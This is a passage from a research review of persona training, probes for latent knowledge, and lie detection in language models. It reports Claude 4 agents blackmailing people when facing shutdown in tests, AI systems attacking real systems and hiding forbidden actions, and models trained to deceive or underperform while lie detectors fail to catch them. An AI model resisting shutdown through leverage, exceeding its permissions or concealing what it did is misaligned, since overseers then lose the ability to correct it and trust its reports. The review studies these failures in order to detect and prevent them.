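| Llama, WinoGrande | 72.6 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 68.8 |
| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen, WinoGrande | 59.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
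| Gemma, WinoGrande | 61.2 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about seven points with both benign personas, roughly four times the standard error of the difference. The drop is especially at odds with the flourishing persona, which is meant to tell people hard truths. Gemma's scores went up slightly, so the drop is not a general effect of the method.

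Qwen's WinoGrande score rose by more than ten points, which is just as hard to explain. A loving constitution wouldn't teach a model to resolve ambiguous sentences, and even the saboteur's score rose by almost eight points. These benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, so fine-tuning can change a score without changing the model's knowledge. Perhaps the original Qwen's score was artificially low for a similar reason.

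The misaligned persona's lower scores are probably deliberate, since it is meant to mislead people. The benign personas seem to have done no large or consistent damage. This conclusion is weaker than the researchers' own and applies to three personas on models with fewer than 10 billion weights. The researchers did not test programming, creative writing or work as an agent.

### Emails written by agents

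An *agent* is a model that carries out a task by using tools, such as a search engine or an email account, often over many steps. In May 2026, other researchers tested ten of the released personas as agents. They gave each model a long system prompt listing its tools, followed by a task, and simulated the tools' replies until the model sent an email. They then ran the email's body through Maiya's classifier.

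F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94 on ordinary chat responses but fell to between 0.29 and 0.55 on the emails. Guessing would give about 0.09, so the personas were still partly present. Models trained with distillation alone scored only 0.18 to 0.26 on the emails, so introspection helped here too.

The drop is large, but the classifier was trained on chat responses, and emails have different conventions. It also has to choose one of the eleven personas, with no option for "none of these". The score could be low because the model has lost its character, or because it expresses the character in a way the classifier's training data didn't include. Human readers could help determine which.

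A smaller problem is that the follow-up bases its claim to have reproduced Maiya's results on scores that measure different things. It compares its plain-chat scores with the paper's 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95, which are close but come from the second-turn test, in which the original model wrote the first answer. This does not affect the gap between chat and email, because the follow-up measured both with the same classifier.

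It is also unclear whether the tools or the emails made the personas fainter. Most people write more formally in a work email than in conversation, and models may have learned to do the same. An easy check would be to ask the models to write similar emails in an ordinary chat. If the personas were just as faint there, the agent setting would not be the cause.

Long tasks may weaken a persona in other ways. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark built from long programming sessions, covers 23 leading models from ten organisations. Some drifted substantially from their usual assistant persona and others hardly at all, and neither a model's developer nor its reasoning ability predicted how much it drifted. Compressing the conversation, as agents often do when it gets too long, did not reliably restore the persona. These were ordinary commercial and open models, so the results don't show whether Maiya's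 method would make them steadier.

### Whether good character carries over

It does no harm if an assistant trained to be sarcastic writes a plain email, but losing a trained character would matter more if that character were supposed to keep the assistant safe. Maiya and colleagues say that traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness help an assistant deal with new and difficult situations, which is a large part of the case for using character training for alignment. Developers cannot anticipate every situation in which a model might do something harmful, but if a model can learn a whole character from examples of that character's behavior, it may act well in situations the examples never covered.

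There is good evidence that traits spread beyond the field in which a model learns them, although much of it concerns bad traits. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned an evil, sycophantic or fabricating character from advice in a single field. The models showed the same traits when advising on health, careers or car maintenance, though the evil character was weaker than the other two.

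Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a pattern in how far this goes. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be how often a model shows the persona in the field it trained on, and $p_{\text{out}}$ how often it does so elsewhere. Across many training runs, the two roughly follow

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. To take invented values, if $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, a persona that appears 50% of the time in training conditions would appear about 16% of the time elsewhere, and one that appears 90% of the time would appear about 61% of the time elsewhere. Qwen and Llama models of different sizes shared much the same line. Training for longer or at a different learning rate mostly moved a model along it, while changing which layers to train could alter its slope.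 If something similar holds for chat and agent work, it may be possible to predict how much of a persona will survive the move, but nobody has tried this with Maiya's models.

Good traits can spread as well. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small adapters on synthetic text consistent with a constitution. The text included no harmful requests, yet the adapters made models better at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards. Their advantage over prompting and steering was greatest in long conversations, where one might expect a persona to fade. But a stronger adapter also makes a model less willing to help with legitimate requests.

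The results seem to depend on the model, however. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate an OpenAI finding that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improves a model's behaviour broadly. The finding replicated on gpt-oss-20b, where the improvement lasted even under prompts that assigned a hostile persona, but the effect was much weaker on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data weren't good enough for the newer models, or that those models had less room to improve.

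The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. In some of its tests, a model works as an agent at a fictional company, learns that it is about to be shut down, and has information it could use for blackmail. Claude 4 models sometimes used it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this happened mainly because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had taken place in chat, without tools, and did not fully carry over to agents. This is similar to what happened with the emails, but the stakes are higher.

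To reduce misconduct, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in dilemmas similar to the test's, but its rate of misconduct only fell from 22% to 15%. They then regenerated the examples with extra instructions that led the assistant to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training, much as Maiya's team removed the constitution. The rate then fell to about 3%. Even so, training on scenarios like the test's did not improve the model's behaviour in separate, broader audits.

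The most effective training data was quite unlike the test. It consisted of conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice consistent with Claude's constitution. With three million tokens of these chats, Kutasov and colleagues matched their best result from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better in the audits. So chat training can change how an agent behaves, but the quality of the advice was crucial. When they skipped a final step in which Claude revised each answer against the constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

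They also found that documents about the constitution taught a model the constitution's contents better than chats containing the same information. They suspect that a model trained on chats may learn only that the assistant tends to say such things about itself, not that they are true. The self-descriptions in Maiya's introspection stage are all in chat form, so it would be worth rewriting the biographies as ordinary documents and comparing the two formats.

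Even after this training, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. So did Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model is not fully tied to the Claude persona. They also caution that a score of zero on their blackmail tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful account from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most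 obvious kind of training transferred badly. Together they suggest that good character carries over to other contexts only when developers choose the training data for that purpose, and that it is hard to know in advance which data will work.

Kutasov and colleagues found a simple change that helped. They added descriptions of tools to some of their safety-training conversations and made the system prompts more varied. The model never needed the tools, and the users' requests stayed the same, but its behaviour in the agent tests improved faster. Maiya could make the same changes to the distillation prompts, then use the email test to check whether the personas weaken less.

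## Reading what a model knows from its activations, and detecting lies

Maiya's two papers on probing for latent knowledge build on Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022).

### Finding truth without labels

CCS turns yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" into contrast pairs, with one version ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It fits a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true. The method works without labels by using the fact that exactly one version is true, so the two probabilities should add up to one.

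If the probe gives the "Yes" version a probability of $p^+$ and the "No" version $p^-$, the loss for that pair is

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The squared bracket measures consistency, and is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The other term measures confidence, and is small when at least one probability is near zero. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the bracket contributes $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$ and the smaller probability contributes $0.2^2 = 0.04$, for a total loss of 0.05. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent, but their loss is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Without the confidence term, a probe that always output 0.5 would have zero loss.

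Before training, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could have achieved a low loss by detecting the final word. After training, the probe sorts the questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group means "yes". They used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so their tests used a little information from the labels.

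CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tested the effect of putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models' answers, so the evidence that CCS can find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one came mainly from UnifiedQA.

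Burns and colleagues also describe a simpler probe that doesn't use the loss. It subtracts one version's normalised activations from the other's and finds the direction in which these differences vary most, their top *principal component*. This works almost as well as CCS, which was an early hint that the logic in the loss might contribute little to CCS's performance.

### The most prominent feature

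Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish knowledge from any other yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse whenever it has an odd number. Its loss would be zero because its answers would be perfectly consistent and confident, even though they would have nothing to do with truth.

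The proof shows only that such probes exist, not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell banana prompts from shed prompts perfectly.

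In a more realistic version, each prompt included a character, Alice, whose opinion of the review was randomly set to positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could do this without representing anyone's opinion, by checking whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the prompt. They conclude that unsupervised probes find the most prominent feature in the activations, which may not be knowledge.

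### Cluster-Norm

Laurito, Maiya and their co-authors designed *Cluster-Norm* to remove such distractions before training the probe. A random word like "banana" can distract the probe even though it appears in both versions of a prompt and should cancel when one subtracts one version's activations from the other's. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this happens because models also represent combinations of features, such as "the label is *positive* and the last word is *banana*", so the gap between the two versions depends on the word.

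Suppose, with invented numbers, that this gap is 3 for banana prompts and 1 for shed prompts along some direction. Ordinary normalisation subtracts the overall average, 2. That leaves +1 for every banana prompt and −1 for every shed prompt, which is just the kind of clean split that gives a low CCS loss. Cluster-Norm instead treats the two kinds of prompt separately:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair, $m_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_i^+ + x_i^-)$.
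2. Group the averages with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself. Banana prompts should end up in one cluster and shed prompts in another.
3. Within each cluster $c$, normalise the positive and negative versions separately, using that cluster's own mean and standard deviation:

$$\tilde{x}_i^+ = \frac{x_i^+ - \mu_c^+}{\sigma_c^+}, \qquad \tilde{x}_i^- = \frac{x_i^- - \mu_c^-}{\sigma_c^-}$$

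4. Train CCS or the principal-component probe on the result.

In the example, this takes 3 from the banana gaps and 1 from the shed gaps, so no trace of the word remains.

The clusters must not depend on the right answer, or this step would remove the truth signal too. Averaging is meant to prevent that. One version in every pair is true and the other is false, so if truth shifts the activations by $+t$ and falsehood by $-t$, the shifts cancel in the average whichever version is true. Laurito and colleagues say this assumption seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation.

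Normalising within clusters could fail if a model classifies a review as positive before it reaches the label. The activations for both versions of the review would then contain that information, and it would remain after averaging. If it were prominent enough to determine the clusters, all the reviews in a cluster would have the same answer, and normalising would remove the difference the probe needs.

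The table gives average accuracy on Mistral-7B, the main model in the paper, for film reviews with random words or Alice's opinion added. Laurito and colleagues used Cluster-Norm only in training and normalised the test data in the ordinary way, because a useful probe should work on text from outside the original clusters.

| Probe | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
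| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Principal component with Cluster-Norm | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Trained with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

With random words, Cluster-Norm closes well over half of the accuracy gap between guessing and a probe trained with labels. Laurito and colleagues found similar gains on most of the five other models they tried. With Alice's opinion, Cluster-Norm improved CCS but barely changed the principal-component probe, and it made probes worse on one small model, Phi-2. Most of the ordinary CCS probes on Mistral had accuracy close to guessing, but only a few tracked Alice's opinion, so it isn't clear what the others tracked.

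Mistral-7B classified 86% of the reviews correctly when asked directly, with no random word in the prompt. Both unsupervised probes did worse than this when the prompt included a random word. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, the model's direct answers were only 59% accurate, and the CCS probe did better, at 0.77.

### A model's knowledge or a character's

Cluster-Norm does not help when the prompt's wording changes how the model approaches a question. Laurito and colleagues asked models to judge true and false claims, many of them designed to mislead people. They used three prompts: a plain question, one that introduced a Professor Smith who avoids common myths, and one that kept the professor's instructions but left out the professor.

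On Mistral-7B, the principal-component probe scored 0.66 with the plain prompt and 0.79 with each of the other two, with or without Cluster-Norm. CCS scored 0.66 with the plain prompt and 0.76 with the professor prompt, and Cluster-Norm changed its scores by at most 0.01. Laurito and colleagues take this to mean that the knowledge feature itself changes with the prompt. But a probe trained with labels scored 0.81 with all three prompts. The information was apparently just as accessible with the plain prompt but less prominent, which is again the weakness Farquhar and colleagues had described.

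Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce one of Farquhar and colleagues' earlier results. In the experiment, Alice sorts texts by topic but always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of Farquhar and colleagues' CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answers. None of Laurito and colleagues' probes on Mistral-7B did, even with ordinary normalisation, so the experiment couldn't show whether Cluster-Norm helps.

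Laurito and colleagues think the most likely reason is that Mistral is much smaller than Chinchilla and doesn't represent Alice's bias as clearly. Mistral did pick up the bias, though. Its accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39% when it was asked directly what Alice would answer, while the principal-component probe still found the correct topic every time. This is one of the paper's better examples of activations containing a right answer that the model's output doesn't give, although the prompt did invite the model to answer as Alice.

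Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem of simulated characters to persist whichever probe is used. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so more consistency tests won't distinguish them from that knowledge. The problem is worse for a model with a trained persona, because the persona is a character present in every conversation, and a probe might find its beliefs instead.

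### Judging which text is better

Maiya's 2025 paper applies probes to a more practical task, using a language model to judge which of two texts is better. Maiya and colleagues give the model two prompts that each contain both texts, one ending "the more coherent summary is Choice 1" and the other ending "Choice 2". They record the activations at the final number, centre them as in CCS, and subtract one from the other.

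With human labels, they fit the probe by logistic regression:

$$P(\text{Choice 1 is better}) = \sigma\big(w^\top(\tilde{x}^+ - \tilde{x}^-)\big)$$

When there are no labels, they take the top principal component of the differences. They tested both kinds of probe on models from four families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 123 billion weights.

On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared, both kinds of probe matched the majority human verdict with an F1 score of about 0.8. They did better than prompting and used the same amount of computation, since prompting also required the model to read each comparison twice, once in each order. On six other datasets, covering summaries, stories and common-sense reasoning, the unsupervised probes beat prompting for every model except the smallest. A probe on a small model usually beat prompting a much larger one from the same family.

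But the prompted models had to answer immediately, and Maiya and colleagues compared only the models' probabilities for "1" and "2". Newer models that reason before answering might do better, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow. The probe is still attractive for someone who needs millions of quick comparisons from a small model.

Training the probes on labelled data improved them further. With 5,000 labelled examples, probes on three Gemma 2 models beat versions of the same models fine-tuned on the same data, whether with LoRA or by adjusting all the weights. Fine-tuning did especially badly on subjective qualities such as coherence and empathy. Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned for only one pass through the data, and they expect fine-tuning to overtake the probes when labels are plentiful.

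The unsupervised probes transferred better between tasks. On Llama 3.1 70B, they scored 0.98 or 0.99 at choosing the right ending for a short story, whichever of the other datasets they were trained on. Probes trained with labels scored between 0.71 and 0.99. The unsupervised probes also had very similar directions on most of the datasets, while the supervised probes' directions were mostly unrelated. Training with labels seems to make a probe learn the details of one task rather than a more general signal.

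Whether that signal is the model's own judgment is less certain. Maiya and colleagues tested this by removing the probe's direction $p$ from the activations at every layer while the model judged texts in the usual way:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot p}{p \cdot p}\,p$$

If the model relied on this direction, its verdicts should have got worse, but its F1 score changed by between −0.01 and +0.03. Maiya and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that their probes find features the model uses to evaluate text. They suggest that many directions may carry the same information, or that the probe may detect how the model responds to a verdict already in the text, which may differ from how it reaches one.

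The probes can therefore predict human preferences well without explaining how the model judges. They are also weaker evidence of latent knowledge than the paper's title implies, because their success is measured by agreement with human preferences, which may be mistaken.

### Detecting lies

A probe that can read what a model represents as true might also reveal when the model writes something it represents as false. Maiya built the Liars' Bench benchmark with Kieron Kretschmar, Walter Laurito and Samuel Marks to test lie detectors of this kind. According to *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's main finding was that detectors do not generalise across types of lie.

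One possible reason is that researchers often train detectors on lies that the model didn't produce itself. Hopkins and colleagues therefore collected about 200,000 labelled examples from the models' own responses in 12 settings. They asked a question neutrally, then again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. The lies included false statements of fact, agreement with a user's mistakes, and deliberate underperformance. Labelling was still difficult, and a final check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels.

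They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half the types of lie and testing on the other half. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing gives 0.5. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it included, but AUROC on new types was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no extra training. But some of the lies were easy to spot from the full conversation because the system prompt had told the model to lie.

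Whether a detector transferred seemed to depend on surface similarity. One trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't draw with text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess, but one trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a company's spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in character, in which case its false statements aren't lies and the labels are wrong. The problem of simulated characters would then affect the data as well as the probe.

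Other studies suggest that lies do have something in common. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes for 16 types of deception. A probe ranked among the three best for its own type only half the time, partly because many probes did well on the same types. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. However, transferring to another language is probably easier than transferring to another kind of lie, and the evidence for transfer between model families was mixed once the researchers controlled for prompt length.

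Most of these lies come from prompts. Safety researchers worry more about models that learn to lie in training. Such models are harder to study, because a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may no longer represent it as blue. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive. They found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

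Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion weights. Some, for example, treat the user as a woman and mention this in their written reasoning, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. To check that the belief affected the models' behavior more widely, the researchers gave them new tasks that depended on it, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings vary with the speaker's gender. The versions based on the newer Qwen model acted on the belief in 78% of these tasks, and those based on the older one in 60%.

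The table shows median *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest responses it does not flag. The column for prompted lies refers to the original Qwen models.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the response | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

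Another detector, a separate language model that reads both the written reasoning and the response, still scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Fine-tuning explains only part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead to produce the gender deception, the probe on the response and the unrelated-questions classifier still did no better than guessing, so both seem to fail on this kind of lie however it arises. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning does appear to have caused its drop.

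Part of the problem is the threshold for calling something a lie. On the trained-in lies, the probe on the response had an AUROC of 0.75, so it tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold was badly placed. An earlier study of the same kind of probe reported catching at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the study's code set the threshold, and when they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

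Their way of making models lie resembles the distillation stage of Maiya's character training. Both generate responses under a system prompt, remove the prompt, and fine-tune the model on what remains. A detector that works on a model told to play a saboteur may therefore do much worse on a model trained to be one. Maiya's misaligned persona would be a natural test of this, if someone could first establish that the model represents its advice as bad.

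For prompted lies, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but could still be useful alongside other ways of auditing it.
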